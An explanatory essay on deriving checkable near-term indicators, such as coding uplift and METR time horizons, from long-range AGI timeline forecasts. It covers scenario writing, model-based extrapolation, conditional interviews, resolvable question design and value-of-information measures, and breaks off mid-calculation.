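# Deriving Checkable Near-Term Indicators from Long-Range AGI Forecasts

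## Why a distant AGI date needs nearer predictions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do, though definitions vary. AI researchers, company heads and professional forecasters publish estimates of when such a system will exist, normally as a single year. They revise these estimates, sometimes by a decade, and those in circulation at the end of 2026 range from 2027 to the middle of the century.

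Suppose one forecaster predicts AGI by 2028 and another by 2050. Until 2028 is over, we cannot tell from the dates alone which forecaster reasons better, and even then the evidence may be thin. A forecast year is usually a median, the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The first forecaster therefore sees a 50% chance that 2028 will end without AGI. If the second sees a 90% chance, reaching 2029 without AGI is only modest evidence for the second forecaster, and the two can go on disagreeing well into the 2030s.

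The reasoning behind an AGI date is easier to test than the date itself. Anyone who expects AGI in 2028 must have beliefs about how fast AI is improving now and why, and those beliefs imply predictions about next year's models and company accounts. In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 because four drivers of progress would all continue through 2028. Nineteen months later, and more than three years before 2030, Todd (2026) checked this argument in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. All four drivers were still working, and his tentative predictions of AI capabilities at the end of 2026 had been too modest. He also checked other people's forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most, and AI experts had also expected progress to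 be slower than it was. Company leaders had been a little too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

### Dates, milestones and indicators

The headline date, meaning the year a forecaster gives for AGI or a similarly distant milestone, is easy to misread. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes people during 2027. They later had to add a note explaining that 2027 was their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. AGI cannot arrive before today, but it could arrive many decades from now. This long tail makes the median later than the mode.

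Median forecasts also change. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Daniel Kokotajlo's median AGI date from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in December 2022. AGI did not arrive in those years, so something that came before it must have moved his median by about four decades.

Forecasters often predict dates for different milestones. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes the time until a system has certain capabilities, the time until it changes the physical world, and the time until people can no longer alter the outcome. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder (AC), as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A forecaster who predicts AC in 2028 and one who predicts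 AGI in 2040 may therefore not disagree.

An indicator is a quantity or event, observable within a few years, whose outcome is evidence about the headline date. To be useful, it must resolve, meaning that a stated source, threshold and date settle the outcome and both sides accept the result. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI specialists and superforecasters, aims to write questions that meet this standard. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives an example: when will self-driving cars account for 20% of American ride-hailing trips?

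Looser wording makes a prediction harder to grade later. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of lines of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a site that grades public predictions, lists this one as a miss. Amodei maintains that it came true at Anthropic and among many of its customers. Both can be right, because nobody had agreed beforehand whose code would count.

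A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked experts for the longest horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR, the research organisation that runs the measurements, posted a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The same experts' median date for AGI was 2050, but their time horizon forecast had almost been reached before the survey closed.

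Even a good measurement may not have a clear link to the milestone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that they do not know which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would.

### Four views behind the dates

Much of the disagreement over AGI dates is about what will happen as companies keep scaling, that is, training models with more computing power and data.

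On the **strong scaling view**, more compute and data, used with roughly today's methods, are enough to reach AGI. Amodei has held a version of this view, which he calls the "Big Blob of Compute", since 2017, and set it out in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He argued that clever techniques matter little compared with a handful of inputs, such as raw compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, and a training objective that still works at enormous scale. His newer evidence is that scores from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, now rise in step with the logarithm of training time, as they did in earlier training. Amodei gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and roughly even odds that it arrives in one to three years.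 Part of his remaining doubt is about work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. The view tends to produce early dates because, if it is right, companies can buy most of what AGI still needs.

Holders of the **weak scaling view** agree that scaling keeps improving AI but think AGI also needs ideas that scaling does not supply. Paraphrasing Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, Patel argued to Amodei that a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of compute and custom-made exercises to master a spreadsheet. He added that his video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's, while a language model does a passable job on the first day but cannot be coached in a comparable way. Amodei agreed it is puzzling that models train on trillions of words, more than any human sees. He guessed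 that this would not matter, because models already learn a good deal from the material they are given during a task.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is probably the best-known figure near this second position. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) notes that his company still has several technical limits to overcome. Yet Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that he now expects AGI in two to three years, after saying three to five earlier in 2026. Under the weak scaling view, the date depends on how close the missing ideas seem. Amodei and Hassabis therefore give nearly the same years for different reasons, and nobody could infer those reasons from the years alone.

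The **plateau view** is that returns to scaling are shrinking and that progress will flatten without a new approach. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and neuroscientist at New York University, has long criticized the current approach. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, argues that language models remain unreliable and very expensive, and may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars being invested in them. He has ruled out AGI in 2027, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. People who expect a plateau give late dates for AGI or none.

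*Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Stanford's long-running AI100 study also concluded in 2026 that scaling is hitting limits. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) cites a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. That answer is equally consistent with the weak scaling view, and the survey is old by the field's standards. Amodei's own evidence may offer a better argument for a plateau. If scores rise with the logarithm of training, each further gain of the same size costs a multiple of the last one, and at some point the money runs out. However, Todd's scorecard covers 18 months in which most forecasters underestimated progress. A plateau had not appeared by the end of that period, though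 one could still come.

The **slow-diffusion view** holds that AI's effects arrive only as fast as organisations and institutions change, whatever AI can do. Its best-known advocates are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology". The main evidence for it is that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, contrasts this precedent with the expectation of near-immediate transformation. Slow diffusion is a claim about effects, so a person can combine it with any of the other three views. On its own, it gives late dates for economic transformation and no date for the technology.

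Amodei expects strong scaling but also a modest lag in adoption. He thinks trillions of dollars in revenue could trail the technology by a year or two, or at most five, because large firms have to get new software past their lawyers and security staff and then explain it to thousands of employees. Patel was unconvinced. He said that companies hire people all the time, and that an AI that can read a firm's entire message history in minutes should be easier to bring in than a new recruit. If firms hold back, he thinks it is more likely because the AI cannot yet do the job. The dispute matters for choosing indicators because uptake would be slow under either explanation.

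### The range of dates at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are at the early end of the range. On 10 November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved them much earlier because of new evidence on the pace of research at Anthropic. The spring LEAP survey is at the late end.

| Forecaster | Milestone | What counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
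| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI | The full range of human cognitive abilities | About 2028 or 2029 |
| LEAP panel | AGI | On sale; beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation; costs at most five times as much as human labour | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it comes before 2100 |

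Differences in definition explain little of the gap. An AI better than top experts at virtually everything would meet LEAP's ability requirement, so it could fall short only on price or commercial release. However, the survey closed six months before the November update, and some panellists may have changed their minds since.

The 2050 figure also makes AGI look closer than the forecasts imply, because it assumes that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. If it happens, the expert medians are a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and 75% by 2065. For a single forecaster with exactly those answers, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. It reaches 50% in about 2057, if the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065, and that is the year to compare with an ordinary median. The same forecaster would give AGI a 20%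 chance by 2039, so someone can forecast a late date and still take an early arrival seriously.

### What a useful indicator has to do

An indicator for testing a distant AGI date must resolve soon, and different views about the date must imply different probabilities for its outcomes. People tend to forget the second requirement. Suppose two surveyors are examining a crack in a house wall. One thinks the foundations are sinking, and the other thinks the plaster shrank years ago and nothing has moved since. Both predict that the crack will still be there tomorrow morning. That prediction will resolve clearly overnight, but it won't help settle their disagreement. Measuring the crack with a gauge for six months would be a better test, since only the first surveyor expects it to widen.

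Forecasters call an outcome that both views expect a shared prediction, and AI supplies many of them. For example, the strong and weak scaling views both predict that next year's models will beat this year's. Tadepalli (2026) gives a less obvious case in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Tadepalli argues that many people with late dates doubt the step from an AI that excels at AI research to one that beats experts in every field, because that step may need data from outside AI research. METR's estimate concerns only AI research, so it bears on how soon AI will automate that research but gives people who expect a ceiling afterward no reason to change their minds. Whether an indicator separates two views therefore depends on which two are compared, and a likelihood ratio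 or a value of information can measure how well it separates them.

A headline date only a year or two away can itself be checked, if someone has defined the milestone. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that the report never defines AGI, so nobody will be able to score the prediction. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone at least has a definition, but it depends on what a company would choose in a situation it may never face, and outsiders will have to infer that choice.

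A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would seriously undermine most current forecasts of AGI in 2050. If none appeared, the AI Futures forecasters would lose some credibility, but later forecasts would gain little support, because many people with early dates also expect none that year. Mowshowitz, for example, thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at under 50%.

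## How to derive near-term predictions from a long-range forecast

Most people who publish an AGI date do not say what should happen before then. There are three ways to get near-term predictions from such a forecast. The forecaster can write a dated scenario that ends in AGI, and anyone can read numbers off it. If the date comes from a quantitative model, the model also gives values for the years in between. A forecaster with neither a scenario nor a model can answer questions about what would change their mind.

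### Route 1: write a dated scenario

*AI 2027* is the best-known scenario of this kind. A forecaster who wants to do the same can follow these steps:

1. Describe the next few months, then the period after that, and continue until the story reaches the milestone. Kokotajlo and colleagues worked this way to the end, scrapped the result and did it again.
2. Attach a number and a date to every trend that matters, such as revenue or the pace of research.
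3. Test the draft on other people. The *AI 2027* team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.
4. Pick a check date, list the numbers due by then, and write beside each one how likely it is.
5. On the check date, estimate how fast the world has moved compared with the scenario, and shift the forecast to match.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) lists the scenario's predictions for the end of 2026. The leading AI company would have annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and AI would make AI software research 1.9 times as fast. The timelines model behind the scenario also predicts a time horizon of about three working weeks at 80% success.

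The predictions in a scenario cover many subjects and have to be consistent with each other. A writer who predicts a gigantic data centre in 2026 must also explain where the funding comes from. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that writing out a complete scenario made them notice questions they had missed.

The main weakness of a scenario is that it follows a single path, which may not match the forecaster's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept the story in 2027, which was still his most likely year, partly because changing it would have been annoying. The post suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". On that reading, the team thought there was about an 80% chance that events would run slower than the story, so it would be no surprise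 if they did. This is why step 4 includes probabilities.

The number the scenario implies can also be unclear. The team's published graph of time horizons contained an error. Actual horizons were growing at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected central line. A newer model, tuned by hand to the same overall speed, gives a horizon of about a year for the end of 2026 instead of three weeks. Anyone using this method should state the numbers in the text so that readers don't have to take them from a chart.

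The overall verdict also depends on what the forecasters quantified. Seven of the 15 predictions graded for 2025 were about compute, so a simple average would have given compute nearly half the weight. The grading team averaged by category instead.

### Route 2: read a model's intermediate values

A model that produces an AGI date has to pass through next year to get there. The steps are:

1. Find a variable in the model that somebody can measure now and that has a strong effect on the date.
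2. Enter the forecaster's own parameters and confirm that the model returns their headline date.
3. Read off the variable's value on the check date, and repeat with other plausible parameters to get a range.
4. For a rival forecaster, work backwards. Find the parameter values that would produce the rival's date, and read off the same variable.

This method gives exact numbers and shows which assumption they come from. However, a model's output may differ from what the forecaster believes. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Eli Lifland set his own median at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, mostly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Forecasts may also be conditional. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-ordered slowdown would make them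 impossible to grade.

### Three anchors for the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's model uses effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Predicting when an Automated Coder will arrive requires an estimate of how much effective compute it would take, which nobody can observe. The team therefore picks something measurable that rises with effective compute, extrapolates it, and guesses the level at which an Automated Coder would exist. They call this an anchor, and by August 2026 they had three.

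METR's **time horizon**, the original anchor, has the best measurements of the three, but the date it gives depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, the horizon must become infinite at some point, so it must at some stage grow faster than an exponential. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's version of the model assumed such a curve and gave 2029. A plain exponential, with his other parameters unchanged, gave 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes how far the parameter controlling this shape could move the Automated Coder date, from 2028 to 2049.

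The required horizon is also uncertain. Kokotajlo asked whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough, or whether it would have to be 100 years. If horizons double every four months, AI systems would reach the second threshold about three and a half years after the first.

A long horizon on test tasks may also be weak evidence of performance on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that estimates based on METR's measurements are 33 times the horizon that OpenAI finds on its own internal work at 80% success, and 41 times Google's. At the same doubling rate, a constant 33-fold gap would mean that real-world work reaches any given horizon about 20 months after test tasks do. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would lengthen the delay.

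Revenue is a less direct anchor. The team relates the leading developer's annualised revenue to a general index of AI capability, then guesses how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company sets aside for customers.

The team now gives most weight to **coding uplift**, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo wanted to use it in December 2025 but lacked a series of good studies to extrapolate. The team prefers it because they have a better idea of what uplift an Automated Coder would provide than of its time horizon or revenue. They also think uplift follows an exponential more closely than the time horizon does, so their forecast depends less on how sharply the curve bends. However, uplift is harder to measure.

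All three anchors gave similar dates in August, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. I would not give the agreement much weight, because the same people chose the parameters for all three and acknowledge that they may have leaned subconsciously toward their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift parameters.

### The three-parameter uplift model

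An uplift of 1x means AI does not help, and 2x means engineers work twice as fast. Uplift minus one is therefore the extra speed from AI, and in the simple model this extra speed doubles at regular intervals. The model has three inputs: uplift today (U), the doubling time in months (T), and the uplift at which an Automated Coder arrives (A).

Uplift after t months = 1 + (U − 1) × 2^(t/T)

Months until the Automated Coder = T × log2[(A − 1) / (U − 1)]

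Kokotajlo's medians in August 2026 were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20x. The extra speed, which is the uplift minus one, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log2(19), or about 4.25, doublings, which is about 21 months at five months each. The Automated Coder would then arrive around May 2028. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since moved their forecasts earlier, but these inputs still make a good worked example.

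The doubling time affects the wait most. If it were ten months instead of five, the wait would double to 42 months. Cutting today's uplift to 1.5x adds one doubling, or five months. Raising the requirement to 32x, the median in the full AI Futures Model, adds less than four months. This small effect is helpful because the requirement is the hardest input to check, as nobody has seen an Automated Coder.

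The evidence for the doubling time is thin. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put uplift at 1.25x for a model released in September 2025 and at 4x for one in use about seven months later. The extra speed above the 1x baseline therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The later model was unusually capable for its date, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to researchers who thought growth was slower.

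The two surveys are not very comparable, either. The 1.25x is a median among people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4x is a geometric mean. Subtracting one also magnifies small errors in the earlier figure. If its true value were 1.5x, the uncorrected doubling time would be 2.7 months instead of two.

### Running the model backwards

Suppose a second, hypothetical forecaster expects the Automated Coder in January 2032. If this forecaster agrees with Kokotajlo about today's uplift and the 20x requirement, the same 4.25 doublings are spread over about 64 months from August 2026, or about 15 months per doubling.

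The two forecasts are almost four years apart, but they imply different uplifts for August 2027. With a five-month doubling time, the extra speed grows 5.3-fold in a year and uplift reaches about 6.3x. With a 15-month doubling time, it grows 1.7-fold and uplift reaches about 2.7x. Checking much sooner, such as in February 2027, would be less useful because the figures would be 3.3x and 2.3x, and measurement error could easily hide the difference.

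A forecaster can give a date of January 2032 without accepting a 15-month doubling time. They might expect rapid growth until the end of 2028 and then a shortage of chips or money, or they might think that today's uplift is much lower than 2x.

| Automated Coder date | Assumed path (illustrative except for the first row) | Uplift in August 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2028 | 2x in August 2026, doubling time 5 months | 6.3x |
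| January 2032 | 2x in August 2026, doubling time 15 months | 2.7x |
| January 2032 | 2x in August 2026, doubling time 9 months until the end of 2028, then 33 months | 3.5x |
| January 2032 | 1.2x in August 2026, doubling time 10 months | 1.5x |

All three paths to 2032 stay well below 6.3x, so the indicator still separates these forecasts. However, the forecasters could still argue at length over what a result of 3.5x means, so the later forecaster should be asked which path they expect before the result comes in. If they put today's uplift at 1.2x, the two forecasters already disagree about the present and could start by settling that.

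### Is steady exponential growth justified?

The AI Futures Project calls exponential growth a reasonable default. Thomas Kwa's simpler model for METR gives a better argument for it. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks in AI research almost instantly. People then have only the remaining 1 − f to do, so the work goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating half the tasks gives an uplift of 2x, and 95% gives 20x.

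Uplift minus one is then f/(1 − f), which is the odds that a given task is automated. METR assumes that f follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off as it approaches 100%. On this curve, each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies those odds by the same amount. So if effective compute grows at a steady rate, uplift minus one grows exponentially, as in the three-parameter model.

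METR's inputs also allow a check on the doubling time. METR assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. It also assumes that going from 50% to 73% automation requires a 4.5-fold to 67-fold increase in effective compute. Together, these assumptions imply a doubling time of roughly five to 14 months. Kokotajlo's five months is at the fast end, and the 15 months in the illustration is just beyond the slow end. The check is loose because METR's inputs are educated guesses and cover all of AI research, not only coding.

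The argument assumes that effective compute grows steadily and that the curve is logistic, and either assumption could be wrong. METR expects growth in computing power to slow after 2029, which would hardly affect a forecast for 2028 but would matter a great deal for a forecast for 2032. By contrast, AI that speeds up research also speeds up the growth of effective compute. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) describes a loop in which more capable AI does more research labour, which produces still more capable AI. This loop could keep shortening the doubling time.

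The logistic curve is most doubtful near its end. If 10% of coding tasks turned out to be beyond AI, uplift could never pass 10x, however fast it had grown. A forecaster who expects such a ceiling might agree with Kokotajlo about August 2027 and still think the Automated Coder will never arrive. The full AI Futures Model instead uses a curve that approaches 105% rather than 100%, so AI eventually does every coding task, and the doubling time shrinks as it nears that point. METR considers the 105% somewhat arbitrary.

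A reader of the AI Futures Project's August update raised a related objection, asking why any speedup, however large, should make a company willing to fire all its programmers, since zero programmers multiplied by 20 is still zero. I think this objection is largely right. Under METR's formula, a 20x uplift leaves 5% of the tasks to people, and a company that fired everyone would have nobody to do them. The 20x is a guess about when AI will also be able to work alone, so I would separately track how much coding AI completes without human help.

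The full model has already failed one test of its intermediate values. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making overall AI progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned a probability below 4% to a speedup that large by November. They have not determined whether the error is in the model's parameters or its structure. They now suspect that assuming exponential growth in labour uplift is too conservative, but they warn that self-reported uplift may be too high.

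### When a forecaster's model has no such variable

Some forecasters have never thought about coding uplift, or don't think it has much to do with AGI. Tadepalli describes people with late dates who doubt that automated AI research leads to AGI. They could accept a coding uplift of 6.3x in August 2027 and keep a headline date of 2050, so running the formula backwards from 2050 would attribute to them a prediction they never made.

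*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* traces many such disagreements to differences in "primitives", the basic concepts people use to understand a subject. It suggests that forecasters try predicting with each other's variables and see where their predictions differ.

A few questions can show whether a variable matters to someone's forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance and sees a 30% chance that uplift will pass 4x by August 2027. They would put AGI by 2035 at 25% if uplift passed 4x by then and 8% if it did not. The variable clearly matters to their forecast, because 25% and 8% are far apart. If both answers had been 10%, we could drop the variable.

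The forecaster's answers also imply an overall chance of 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 8%, or about 13%, rather than their original 10%. The post treats this kind of inconsistency as informative, since thinking about the variable has evidently changed the forecaster's mind. The forecaster should decide which figure they believe before anyone records it.

### Route 3: ask what would change their mind

If none of the available variables matters to the forecaster, they will have to supply their own. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, developed an interview for this purpose at the Forecasting Research Institute. They spoke to 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Their distant question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, but the procedure works equally well for an AGI date:

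1. Ask for the probability of the distant outcome, such as AGI by 2035. Accept a rough number, but not one that depends on some condition.
2. Ask what main forces will push that probability up or down.
3. Name a near date and ask which events before it would change the probability most. Each event should be at least 10% likely in the forecaster's opinion.
4. After five to ten minutes, read the list back and have the forecaster choose the best event or combine several.
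5. Ask how likely the event is, and what the probability of AGI would be if it happened and if it did not.
6. Give the notes to someone else, who turns the event into a question that will resolve.

The interviewer should avoid leading questions and leave silences for the forecaster to fill. Several experts told McCaslin and colleagues that the format made them think differently, and the resulting questions were more informative than popular ones on forecasting platforms. Unlike a scenario or a model, an interview can also reveal an indicator that the interviewer had not thought of.

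Interviewees tended to propose dramatic events that were unlikely to happen, when duller, more probable ones would have been more useful. The team initially set the dates for these events at 2030, 2050 and 2070, which did not suit people who expected rapid progress. For a forecast of when AGI will arrive, I would ask about events in the next 12 to 24 months. The team also regretted not asking how likely each event was, because that probability is needed to work out how informative the event should be. A few interviewees, mostly older professors, would not keep to the format, and their answers were sometimes impossible to turn into questions.

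The method takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues wrote 75 questions and now recommend only one or two per interview. It also assumes people can predict how they would react to an event that has not happened. Nobody will know how well the original participants did this until their questions start to resolve in 2030.

Forecasters can ask themselves which near-term results would change their forecasts. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reported that Kokotajlo would take a fourfold or greater rise in AI revenue during 2026 as evidence for an earlier date, and a rise of twofold or less as evidence for a later one. This is clearer than most public forecasts, but he did not say how far either result would move his date or how he would interpret a threefold rise.

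In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) similarly interpreted the loose idea that 2025 might bring very fast progress as a time horizon of eight hours at 50% success by about August. Horizons had not reached eight hours, although they were doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 185 days in 2024. Progress was therefore faster than before but well short of the very fast case, and he revised his timeline accordingly.

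### Writing a question that resolves

All three routes produce statements like "coding uplift will be about 6x next summer", which two people could still argue about when the time comes. McCaslin and colleagues had a separate team turn interview notes into questions, using a template. The writer first drafted several versions of a question. The writer and a reviewer then compared them on these points:

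- how much of the forecaster's original idea the question captures, and how efficiently;
- cases in which it would resolve "yes" although the idea was wrong (a false positive), or "no" although the idea was right (a false negative);
- how clear and practical it would be to resolve;
- how much effort a forecaster needs to understand it.

Adding conditions to a question removes false positives, but it also makes the question harder to understand and less likely to resolve "yes". Joining two conditions with "and" helps when each is a weak sign by itself, while joining them with "or" helps when a single strong sign would miss too many of the relevant cases.

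A forecasting question should specify who publishes the result and which version counts. For example, METR has revised its set of test tasks, so the AI Futures Project had to adjust its comparison with *AI 2027*. If the source might become unavailable, the question should also name a substitute. One question in *Conditional Trees* depended on whether the philosopher Joe Carlsmith would say that a certain kind of AI existed, and it named a panel of experts to decide in his place if he was unavailable.

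The forecaster should also state whether the published estimate settles the prediction when the margin of error is wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January prediction that the longest time horizon at 50% success would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By early March, METR had measured about 12 hours for a new model, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval contains Cotra's entire 15-to-40-hour range, so only the point estimate could have settled the question.

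**Threshold.** McCaslin and colleagues adjusted thresholds so that neither answer was close to certain. To compare two forecasts, the threshold should also lie between them. For forecasts of 6.3x and 2.7x, about 4x is a sensible choice because it is equally far from both in ratio terms. Counting only the speed above 1x, the higher forecast is about 1.8 times the threshold, and the threshold is about 1.8 times the lower forecast.

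But the threshold has to be on the same scale as the source that will settle the question. Anthropic's staff survey had already reached 4x in April 2026, while Kokotajlo, who discounts such self-reports, put the real figure at 2x in August. A question that took its threshold from his scale and its answer from the survey would already have been settled when it was asked. Asking about growth within the survey avoids this problem. If staff exaggerate the extra speed by the same proportion each time, the exaggeration cancels out.

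Each forecasting question should give the measurement period and the last day on which a published result will count. Companies may report months late, and if a question gives only "August 2027", it is unclear whether a survey from June would count.

For the two uplift forecasts, a draft might look like this:

> Will the geometric mean of the coding speedups reported by Anthropic's technical staff, minus one, be at least three times as large in a survey carried out between July and September 2027 as in one carried out between July and September 2026? Only figures published by 31 December 2027 count. The question is void if either survey is missing, or if Anthropic changes the wording or the way it selects staff.

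The May 2028 forecast implies growth of about 5.3 times and the constant-growth path to January 2032 about 1.7 times, so they give opposite answers to the question. The result could be a false positive if the staff who gain most from AI become more likely to reply, or a false negative if people start comparing the newest model with last year's and forget what working without AI was like. The question also depends on Anthropic running and publishing both surveys, and it would be sensible to write a second question that uses an outside measurement.

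## How to measure what an indicator would tell us

The draft question about the coding speed of Anthropic's staff distinguishes an early forecast from a late one. But someone with 30 candidate questions also needs a number to decide which ones are worth tracking.

The right measure depends on who is using the indicator. A reader who is undecided between two views can use a likelihood ratio. A forecaster testing their own AGI date needs the value of information (VOI), and two forecasters who disagree need the value of discrimination (VOD).

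### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation on one view divided by its probability on another. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

Odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives a 30% chance to the view behind a 2028 date for the Automated Coder and 70% to the view behind a 2032 date, which makes the odds 3 to 7. The coding question has an 80% chance of a "yes" if the 2028 view is right and a 20% chance if the 2032 view is right, so the likelihood ratio of a "yes" is 4. A "yes" would change the odds to 12 to 7 and raise the reader's confidence in the 2028 view from 30% to 63%. A "no" has a likelihood ratio of 20% divided by 80%, or one quarter, and would lower that confidence from 30% to about 10%.

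Both views may predict the same result, such as next year's best model beating this year's on some test. If the 2028 view gives this a 95% chance and the 2032 view 90%, a "yes" raises the reader's confidence in the 2028 view only from 30% to 31%. A "no" would halve the odds and lower that confidence to below 18%, but the reader should give a "no" less than a 9% chance. A large likelihood ratio for one answer therefore doesn't guarantee that a question is useful, because the effect of each answer has to be weighted by its probability.

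### Value of information

VOI does this weighting for a single forecaster. It uses these quantities:

- U is the distant event, such as AGI arriving before 2035, and P(U) is the probability the forecaster gives it today.
- c means that the indicator comes out "yes", and ¬c means that it comes out "no". P(c) and P(¬c) are the forecaster's probabilities for the two answers and add up to 100%.
- P(U|c) is the probability the forecaster would give U after learning that the answer was "yes", and P(U|¬c) is the same for "no".

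VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(¬c) × KL(P(U|¬c) ‖ P(U))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a new probability is from an old one. For a yes-or-no event with old probability p and new probability q, it is:

KL(q ‖ p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

KL is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If q is the right probability, KL is the average score a forecaster loses by continuing to say p. VOI is therefore how much a forecaster expects their score to improve from learning the indicator's outcome.

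An important event can have no VOI. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of Eve, who gives a 3% chance to an AI catastrophe and a 15% chance to a cyberattack that kills or injures at least 100 people before 2030. Such an attack would not change her 3% estimate, so both KL terms are zero.

A raw VOI is hard to interpret, because a forecaster who is already nearly certain has little left to learn. The most informative indicator imaginable would reveal U itself, and its VOI equals the entropy of U, a standard measure of uncertainty:

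H(U) = −P(U) × log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log(1 − P(U))

Dividing VOI by H(U) gives it as a percentage of the maximum possible VOI. This makes forecasters easier to compare, because someone who gives U a 25% chance has about 70 times as much to learn about U as someone who gives it a 0.1% chance.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, provide a realistic set of numbers. A forecaster gives U a 25% chance and the indicator a 20% chance of "yes". They would lower U to 6.2% after a "yes" and raise it to 29.7% after a "no". With logarithms to base 2, which give an answer in bits, the calculation is:

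1. For "yes", KL = 0.062 × log2(0.062/0.25) + 0.938 × log2(0.938/0.75) = 0.178.
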